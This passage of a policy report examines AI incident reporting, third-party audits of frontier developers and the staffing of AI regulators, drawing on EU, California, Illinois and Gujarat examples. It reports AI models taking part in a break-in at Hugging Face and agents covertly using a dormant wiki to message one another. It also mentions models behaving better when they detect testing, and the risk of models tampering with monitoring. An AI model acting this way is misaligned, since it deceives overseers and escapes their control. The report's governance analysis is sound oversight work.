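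Lawyers and researchers disagree about how far EU law covers internal models. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market and that the duty to report incidents is tied to market access. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly, noting that it can cover a system a company puts into service for its own use, that its main research exemption is narrow, and that incident reporting under the code of practice applies throughout a model's life. Küsters's reading fits the research prototype better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which also took part in the attack. The Commission could settle much of this by publishing its own interpretation.

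In a second OpenAI incident, in the spring, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found it. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. It is also unclear which duty applied, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents and promised a framework within weeks, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

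California's SB 53 deals with internal use more explicitly. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries don't include the underlying test data and that nobody independent verifies them. They also note that the law doesn't define which changes to a model require an updated disclosure before the next summary.

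Developers have some good reasons to resist broader reporting duties. They run many experiments, reports could expose trade secrets, and a company that must report everything alarming it finds may choose to look less hard for problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to combine and anonymise routine reports, and setting a minimum standard for risk assessments so that no company gains by skipping them. These seem sensible compromises, though an anonymous report won't help an authority that needs to stop a particular company.

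### The risk to insiders

When a company never releases a model, its employees may be the only people who can tell an authority that something is wrong. They can lose their jobs for speaking, and the law may protect them less if they speak to an outside evaluator instead of a regulator.

Suppose an AI company dismisses a safety researcher for telling an evaluator more than the company's rules allowed. Both sides could be partly right, because a company that holds dangerous research and customers' data needs rules about who can share what, and a researcher could break one while trying to give the evaluator a full picture. To judge the case, an investigator would need to see the messages, the terms on which the company allowed contact with the evaluator, and how it had treated other employees who broke the same rules.

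Employees who see a colleague lose their job in a dispute like this may say less to evaluators, whoever was right. Whistleblower laws may not reassure them, because such laws usually protect reports to an authority or a manager, and METR is neither. Legislators could extend protection to employees who give information to an evaluator their company has approved. A developer could provide some of that protection itself by stating in writing, before an inquiry starts, what its staff may share.

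### Signs that a reporting system is failing

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. They found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Where a system does exist, one bad sign is that the authority keeps learning about incidents from victims, journalists or company blogs. It can measure this by recording, for each serious incident, whether the developer's notice arrived first.

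A lack of reports is harder to interpret, because it may mean that nothing happened, that the threshold is too high or that developers are ignoring the law. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee of the California Assembly, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their models. If incidents like these are public and the official count is still zero, regulators should suspect that the threshold is too high before they credit developers with a clean record.

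Long delays between an event and its discovery are another warning sign. If developers find old incidents only after a competitor admits to one, as Anthropic did, they probably weren't looking routinely. Authorities should track the time from event to discovery separately from the time from discovery to report, because legal deadlines usually limit only the second.

The letter published by Rep. Casar's office also complains that Anthropic withheld information members of Congress had requested. If companies can decline to answer questions about an incident without consequence, the authority is relying on their goodwill. It is also a bad sign if the authority receives reports but asks no follow-up questions, or if employees take their concerns to reporters while the official whistleblower channel goes unused.

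An authority can check its reporting threshold by asking each developer, once or twice a year, to list the incidents it decided not to report and explain why. If the list includes a break-in at another company, the threshold is too high.

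## Auditing AI developers

An authority that relies on developers for its facts needs a way to check what they say. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), thorough audits of frontier developers, with access to confidential information about the whole company, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples of more limited audits. Companies in other industries have been audited for decades, and that experience suggests that who hires the auditor matters as much as what the auditor is allowed to see.

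### Choosing a standard and a scope

An auditor can check a company against the law, technical standards, industry good practice or the company's own commitments. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. Most laws also let developers write their own safety policies, so an auditor mostly checks whether a company keeps its own commitments.

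Auditing developers against their own promises is worth doing if the promises are specific. If a developer has promised not to release a model before testing whether it can help make biological weapons, an auditor can ask for the results, the date and the name of the person who approved the release. A promise to take "appropriate measures" gives the auditor almost nothing to check.

The auditor also has to decide how much of the company to examine. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors," in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part of a company and readers apply it to the whole. They describe four ways this happens:

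- The auditor sees the flagship product but not riskier models elsewhere in the company. An audit of OpenAI's released models would have missed the internal prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.
- The company changes the settings after the test, for example by loosening a filter or letting the model use a new tool.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but help carry it out as an agent working through many small steps.
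- The public product is secure but the company's own computers are not. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without any of the product's safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to cover a company's models, systems, computing hardware and management. Audits should cover hardware because records of how a company used its chips can reveal an undisclosed training run.

The choice of standard also limits an audit's scope. California's and New York's laws do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, so an auditor who checked only compliance with those laws would have no reason to look for such harms. The auditor should also be free to widen the scope after finding something suspicious, which METR could not do when OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation.

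### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can learn from querying a model, from examining its internals, and from information about how the company built and deployed it.

With query access, often called black-box access, an auditor sends requests to the model and reads the answers, as a customer would. One bad answer proves that a fault exists, but the auditor can't rule out faults this way because nobody can try every possible request. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides evidence about the system itself and not just the company's description of it.

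White-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, lets auditors search for failures far more efficiently by calculating which changes to a request would push the model towards a bad answer. Auditors can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability the developer suppressed comes back.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can tell it in some chats that the user is conservative and in others that the user is liberal, then compare the answers. If they match, the model may still pander on topics the auditor did not try. An auditor with access to the internals can check whether the model's internal activity contains any trace of the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model has nothing to base the pandering on. This is stronger evidence, but not proof,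 because such methods are imperfect, as the researchers acknowledge, and may have missed the trace.

An auditor cannot tell whether managers ignored a warning by querying a model or inspecting its internals. That requires what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add records of decisions and interviews with staff.

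| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a particular fault exists | Whether there are others, and what causes them |
| Model internals | Much more about hidden abilities and worst-case behaviour | Whether the company followed its own procedures |
| Company records and staff | What the company knew, and what it did about it | Whether it withheld or altered records |

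Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. The risk is real, but Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce it. Auditors can run their analyses on the developer's own servers without copying the model, or work in a secure room at its offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements can add penalties for leaks. They also point out that developers regularly recruit each other's staff, who may carry more secrets to a competitor than an auditor would. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. As of January 2026, they had tested it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

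### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much to trust each one.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
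| 2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
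| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The most important difference is between the second and third levels, because an auditor at the lower two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but has to assume that the company is not lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if investment began soon.

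The researchers call their cost figures loose estimates, but the costs are small for the companies concerned. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers, so a $1 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.2% of its revenue. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from an audit requirement. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend, but it does not affect their account of what auditors can miss.

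### Testing, reporting and following up

Once auditors have access, the main danger is that the developer influences the tests. Auditors should choose their own methods and write down beforehand what they will measure and what would count as a failure, so that nobody can change the criteria after seeing the results. They should keep some tests secret from the developer, repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

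The auditor's report should state the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasons, and anything the auditor did not examine and why. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft but keep its objections on the record. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

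The European Union's Digital Services Act is a useful model for following up on audits. Cooley (2026) compares its audit requirement for large online platforms with the new one in Illinois. Under Article 37, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will make them or why it won't. Outsiders can compare the opinions from one year to the next.

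The Act has two weaknesses that AI legislators should try to avoid. Platforms select their own auditors, and some duties are very broad, such as the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same measures are enough, which gives a platform a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

### What happened when polluters could not choose their auditors

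Audits go wrong most often because the company being audited pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. The best experimental evidence of this problem comes from factories in India.

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

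But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Evidently some auditors skipped some of the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, leaving 240 under the old rules. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, so that the least accurate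 auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate received 52,500.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had engineers check some of the plants audited under it. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

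The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not from better auditors.

The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own research centre, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The size of the effect also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

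The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. If the regulator had never acted on audits, the auditors might have become more truthful without the plants becoming any cleaner.

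Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now matches auditors to plants, so neither officials nor auditors can choose, J-PAL reports.

### When nobody knows who should have had an audit

New York City's experience with hiring software shows that an audit requirement can fail before an auditor starts work. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs and promotions must obtain an independent bias audit of the tool and publish a summary. The law has applied since 5 July 2023 and requires a minimum set of tests, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). The tests compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

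In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues, working with student investigators, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 (fewer than 5%) had posted an audit. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool needs no audit. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, so some may have read the law narrowly.

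In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. His team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective."

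The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). These were the employers it most needed to find. Job applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they could hardly be relied on to complain. The city has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

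Frontier developers are few and well known, so an authority can easily list the companies that need an audit, but listing the models each company uses internally will be much harder.

### Illinois's audit requirement compared with Gujarat's

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must assess the company's internal controls.

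The law, SB 315, gives auditors good access on paper. According to Wilson Sonsini, a developer must give them everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

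Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden says it covers compliance with the Act's obligations, while DLA Piper (2026) quotes a narrower duty to audit compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks. Under that duty, an auditor might never check whether the company reported its incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* adds that the test is whether the developer has "substantially complied," so the auditor must judge how many lapses to allow.

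The law also has rules on auditors' independence, though the developer still hires the auditor. An auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
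| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer |
| Can pay depend on the findings? | In practice, yes | Only on their accuracy | No |
| Independent rechecks | Very little oversight | 20% of readings | No routine rechecks announced |
| Who sees the results | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | State authorities, and the public in redacted form |

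SB 315 looks more like the system that failed on the features that the experiment changed. Its ban on paying auditors for a particular result is an improvement, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. Qualifications and the threat of losing certification did not solve that problem in Gujarat.

There are also reasons to expect Illinois to do better. Outsiders will be able to criticise the published reports. AI auditors may also have valuable reputations to protect, whereas some of Gujarat's auditors competed to sell the cheapest paperwork. We can't tell from one experiment with factories how large these differences will be.

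The rechecks worked partly because each auditor visited many plants, so Illinois could not copy them exactly. If each visit has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who visits ten plants has a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of at least one recheck. An AI auditor with a single client would face only a 20% chance. It would be better to have a second auditor repeat a small, randomly chosen part of every audit, such as one safety test and one release decision. The second auditor would need a preserved copy of the model, because the developer may have changed it since the first audit.

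Random assignment is also harder when there are only a few specialist auditors and some may hold shares in the developer or have recently worked there. The state could instead choose from a list of auditors with no such ties and collect the fee from developers through a levy. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment through insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy but recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Gujarat results seem strong enough to justify trying state assignment before 2028, when developers and auditors will start to form relationships that are hard to undo.

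### Objections to auditing frontier developers

Critics can fairly say that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. SB 315 requires them to follow, in Skadden's words, "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but those standards do not define a safe AI model. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which mainly covers evaluators' independence, access and disclosures.

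An audit can be useful before anyone agrees on how safe a model must be. An auditor can still establish facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it described, whether it left out bad results, and whether someone overruled the safety team. Readers may mistake favourable answers to these questions for a finding that the model is safe, so the audit report should explain the difference prominently.

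Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI in late 2025. Among the evaluators, METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half from the law's passage to build expertise.

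There may be enough auditors for a handful of developers if lead auditors bring in specialists on security or biology, and if academics with the right skills train as auditors. There probably aren't enough for audits at the higher levels of assurance. Requiring more audits than competent people can carry out would encourage superficial ones, so the state should expand the requirement only as the number of auditors grows.

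A yearly audit will be out of date for most of the year because models improve quickly. Even small updates can change a model's behaviour within days.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking faster-changing things more often. An auditor could examine management and security once or twice a year, carry out a shorter review after each major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in a model's behaviour. Each conclusion would apply only to a stated model version and set of safeguards, and would lapse if these changed significantly. However, nobody has agreed on what counts as a significant change. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, but a threshold that is too high would let a company avoid review by splitting a large change into several small ones.

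A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, so auditors should compare their test results with records of that use.

### A checklist for judging an audit regime

- Can the authority list the companies that need an audit without relying on them to come forward?
- Is the standard specific enough for a company to fail? If every company passes for several years, the authority should find out why.
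- Who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who decides whether to hire the same auditor again?
- How much of the auditor's income comes from one client? In other fields, a share of 10% or 15% raises concern.
- Does the scope include internal models, security and management decisions, and can the auditor widen it?
- Does the published report state what access the auditor had and what the company refused to provide?
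- Does someone independent repeat part of the work, and how often do they reach a different result?
- Which changes to a model or its safeguards cancel the audit's conclusions before the next one is due?
- By what date must the company respond to a bad finding, and has the authority ever acted on one?

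## Staffing a regulator that can keep up

Audits, incident reports and demands for documents all create work for the responsible authority. How much it can handle depends on its regulatory capacity, meaning its staff, skill, money, legal powers and tools. In the EU, the legal powers were in place before most of the staff.

### What a single case requires

Suppose the European Commission suspects that a developer released a model without the safeguards it had promised. Evaluators have to design tests that show whether the safeguards work. Engineers have to run the model, either on the developer's servers or on the Commission's own computers, which must be secure because a thief could use weights stolen from a regulator as freely as weights stolen from the developer. Investigators go through records and interview staff. Lawyers check that each demand is within the Commission's powers and that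 its decision will survive an appeal. A shortage of staff in any of these jobs can delay the others.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* describes technology specialists working in "multi-disciplinary case teams" to investigate possible breaches. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) invited technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals to apply for about 40 contract posts that it expects to fill during 2027.

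### 36 people and more than 30 companies

Stan's figure of 36 people for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models is the lowest of several. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that in June the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined.

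Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, also reports that the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies. The evaluation unit therefore has at most 1.2 people per company, or 2.4 if the compliance unit is included. Forty more staff would raise the combined maximum to 3.7.

The ratio makes the evaluation unit look weaker than it is, because only some of those companies make models with systemic risk. But it leaves out much of the AI Office's work. Recent amendments made the office responsible for AI products that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large online platforms.

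Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six people three months. The office's 36 staff could finish 24 a year if they did nothing else, or 12 if guidance, meetings and incidents took half their time. Ten providers that each released three major models a year would produce 30 models. At 12 evaluations a year, the office would cover 40% of them, and many of its results would arrive after the next model was out. These assumptions are only illustrative, but the office would need to be much faster or much larger to keep up.

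Recruitment has also been slower than planned. In September 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and meant to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but Virkkunen reported "more than 140" the following June. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission received dozens, but Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the post was still empty in May 2025. It remained empty in September. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

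Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people. The organisation Pour Demain later recommended 160 by 2030. With 71 staff and 40 more on the way, the two units would reach 111 if nobody left.

The Commission can get some expertise from outside. It has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). According to Lawfare, the panel can issue an alert about a systemic risk, which allows the AI Office to evaluate the model concerned. The office can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. The panel helps with difficult technical questions, but outside advisers can't run daily casework.

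### National authorities in the EU

The AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), but national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be its single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, and 高 still cited that figure in August.

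A country can name a contact point without having anyone to do the work. Poland planned a new AI regulator that would bring scarce specialists together. After budget pressure, a draft law of February 2026 kept the regulator but moved its day-to-day enforcement staff into the Ministry of Digital Affairs, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. The change may save money, but it leaves the regulator dependent on a ministry for its staff.

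National authorities have some time to catch up because the EU has postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027. The problem also exists outside Europe. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

### Britain, the United States and a nuclear regulator

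Britain has more technical staff than the EU's AI Office but no law for them to enforce. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Transformer reports that it began with £100 million (about $135 million), while the AI Office had €46.5 million (about $55 million). The institute tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation, but it can't fine developers or order them to withdraw a model.

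The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a similar role and much less money. It tests models under voluntary agreements and is part of the Commerce Department, which renamed it in June 2025. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year. According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the same department.

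The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is an example of a mature regulator. In 2024 it had roughly 2,800 staff and a budget of about $1 billion, and it oversaw 94 power reactors. That is about 30 employees per reactor, although many work on other things, such as the medical use of radioactive materials. The commission can refuse a licence or shut down a plant, and it stations inspectors permanently at the plants.

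Nobody has shown that AI needs the same ratio. But assigning 30 people to each of the five most advanced developers would take 150 people, close to the number Pour Demain recommended. That recommendation is therefore modest by the standards of another dangerous industry.

### Pay and hiring rules

Recent AI Office vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Governments can pay more for scarce skills. Britain's Cabinet Office advertised for an AI innovation director at up to £163,000 (Dunton, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*), although that job isn't in a regulator. Paying 40 specialists an extra €200,000 each would cost €8 million a year. The usual objections are that colleagues doing equally hard work will resent the higher pay, and that a government still can't match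 the companies' salaries.

AISI's record suggests that a government doesn't have to match AI companies' salaries to recruit their staff. AISI pays more than a typical civil service job, has hired senior people from DeepMind and OpenAI, and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and its hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025. Hiring faster would have few drawbacks. Opening posts to other nationalities is harder, because the Commission would be giving foreign citizens access to confidential material about models that governments regard as strategically important.

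### Charging developers for supervision

A fee on developers would make a regulator less dependent on the yearly budget. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission must already charge very large platforms and search engines an annual fee for their supervision, and publish how much it collected and spent. If 160 AI supervisors cost €200,000 each per year, including overheads, the total would be €32 million, or about €1.1 million for each of 30 providers. That would be a negligible expense for large developers but might not be for a small one, so the fee should rise with revenue or computing power.

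Supervisory fees need careful design. The Digital Services Act caps its fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. A fast-growing AI developer can lose money for years while releasing some of the world's most capable models. Companies also challenge fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

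Fees can also give a regulator a financial interest in the industry's growth. Money alone may not produce enforcement, as the Dutch data protection authority's experience suggests.

### Secondments and regulatory capture

Companies could lend regulators some of their engineers, who would bring current knowledge that no training course provides. The danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. An engineer who expects to return to a developer in a year has little reason to make trouble for it. Even an honest engineer may have absorbed the company's view of which risks matter.

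A regulator can be captured without being bribed, and one that is short of expertise is especially vulnerable. The US Federal Aviation Administration had long authorised Boeing employees to carry out parts of aircraft certification on its behalf, and it delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX this way before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congressional investigators later criticised Boeing's influence and the agency's oversight.

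Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, found that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers were US companies, while some 350 organisations representing civil society, academics and European businesses had more limited access. The proportion alone proves little, since many of the main providers are American. The unequal access is more worrying, because the companies could answer the other participants' arguments without those participants in the room.

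Permanent hires from industry are safer than secondees, who have a job to return to. A regulator that does use secondees should keep them off cases involving their employer or its close competitors, publish their names, and restrict what work they can do for some time after they leave. These rules will deter some good candidates. Secondees are probably most useful for building test software and training colleagues, and least suitable for deciding whether a company broke the law.

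### Sharing tests between countries

When several countries each test the same model for the same dangerous ability, they duplicate work and lose time they could spend on something else. Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU are developing common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Lawfare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

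Countries can share methods much more easily than evidence. A developer that gives one institute voluntary access may forbid it to pass on the results, and the Commission has confidentiality duties for information it obtains by legal order. If countries all rely on one test and it is wrong, they all make the same mistake. One country could sensibly run the full test and a second repeat a sample of it, with each authority still making its own legal decision.

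### Using AI to supervise AI

AI tools could let a small staff read far more evidence. They could compare a developer's safety framework with thousands of internal records, sort incident reports, or run the same test on every new version of a model. METR's investigators, who spent only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, used AI models heavily.

But the company under investigation supplied those models free. A regulator should avoid depending on a developer in this way, because the developer could withdraw its tools during a dispute, and its model might overlook evidence against itself or its maker. Running an open-weight model on the regulator's own computers would remove the first risk and keep confidential records in the building, though the tool would be somewhat weaker.

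The regulator also has to know how often the tool misses violations. It can hide 50 invented violations among real records and count how many the tool flags. If the tool flags 45, its detection rate is 90% for violations of that kind, but the rate may be different for kinds the regulator didn't think to include. A person should still check any finding that could lead to a penalty, since the company is entitled to see the evidence and challenge it.

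### Licensing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a larger change. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident. It would license private regulators to achieve them and require each AI developer to hire one. These regulators would write detailed rules, monitor their clients and compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that fell short.

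Private regulators could pay market salaries and work in several countries, which would ease the staffing problem. But the scheme has a conflict of interest like the one in Gujarat, because a developer would prefer a lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent leniency by measuring outcomes, which works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one private regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the first group would still have a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99^10), compared with 99% for the second. The government probably couldn't tell from the results that the first group's annual risk was ten times higher.

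A related California bill, SB 813 of 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill did not become law that year. Its main weakness was that a lax certifier could have shielded developers from these lawsuits, one of the few pressures on them that don't depend on a regulator's staff. Private regulators look more promising for frequent, measurable harms, such as errors in medical software, than for catastrophic ones. In either case, the government would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a private regulator was doing poor work.

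### How outsiders can judge a regulator's capacity

Total staff is a poor measure of a regulator because it doesn't measure how much work the staff finish. The Commission started quickly, sending its first requests for information 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent incidents. But finishing a case is much harder than sending a request. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later, in December 2025. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in two years.

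Outsiders can estimate how long an authority's cases take even if it doesn't publish the figure. When the number of open cases is roughly steady, the average duration in years equals the number open divided by the number closed each year. An authority with 20 open cases that closes ten a year therefore takes about two years per case.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
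| Time to open a case | Days from the first credible warning to a formal investigation | Opening a case commits the authority to very little |
| Time to close a case | Median duration, along with the age of the oldest open case | The authority may choose easy cases or settle cheaply |
| Models tested before release | Models the authority tested itself, divided by all those released that the law covers | A brief test counts the same as a thorough one |
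| Vacancy rate | Empty posts divided by funded posts, separately for technical staff | A government can lower it by cutting posts |
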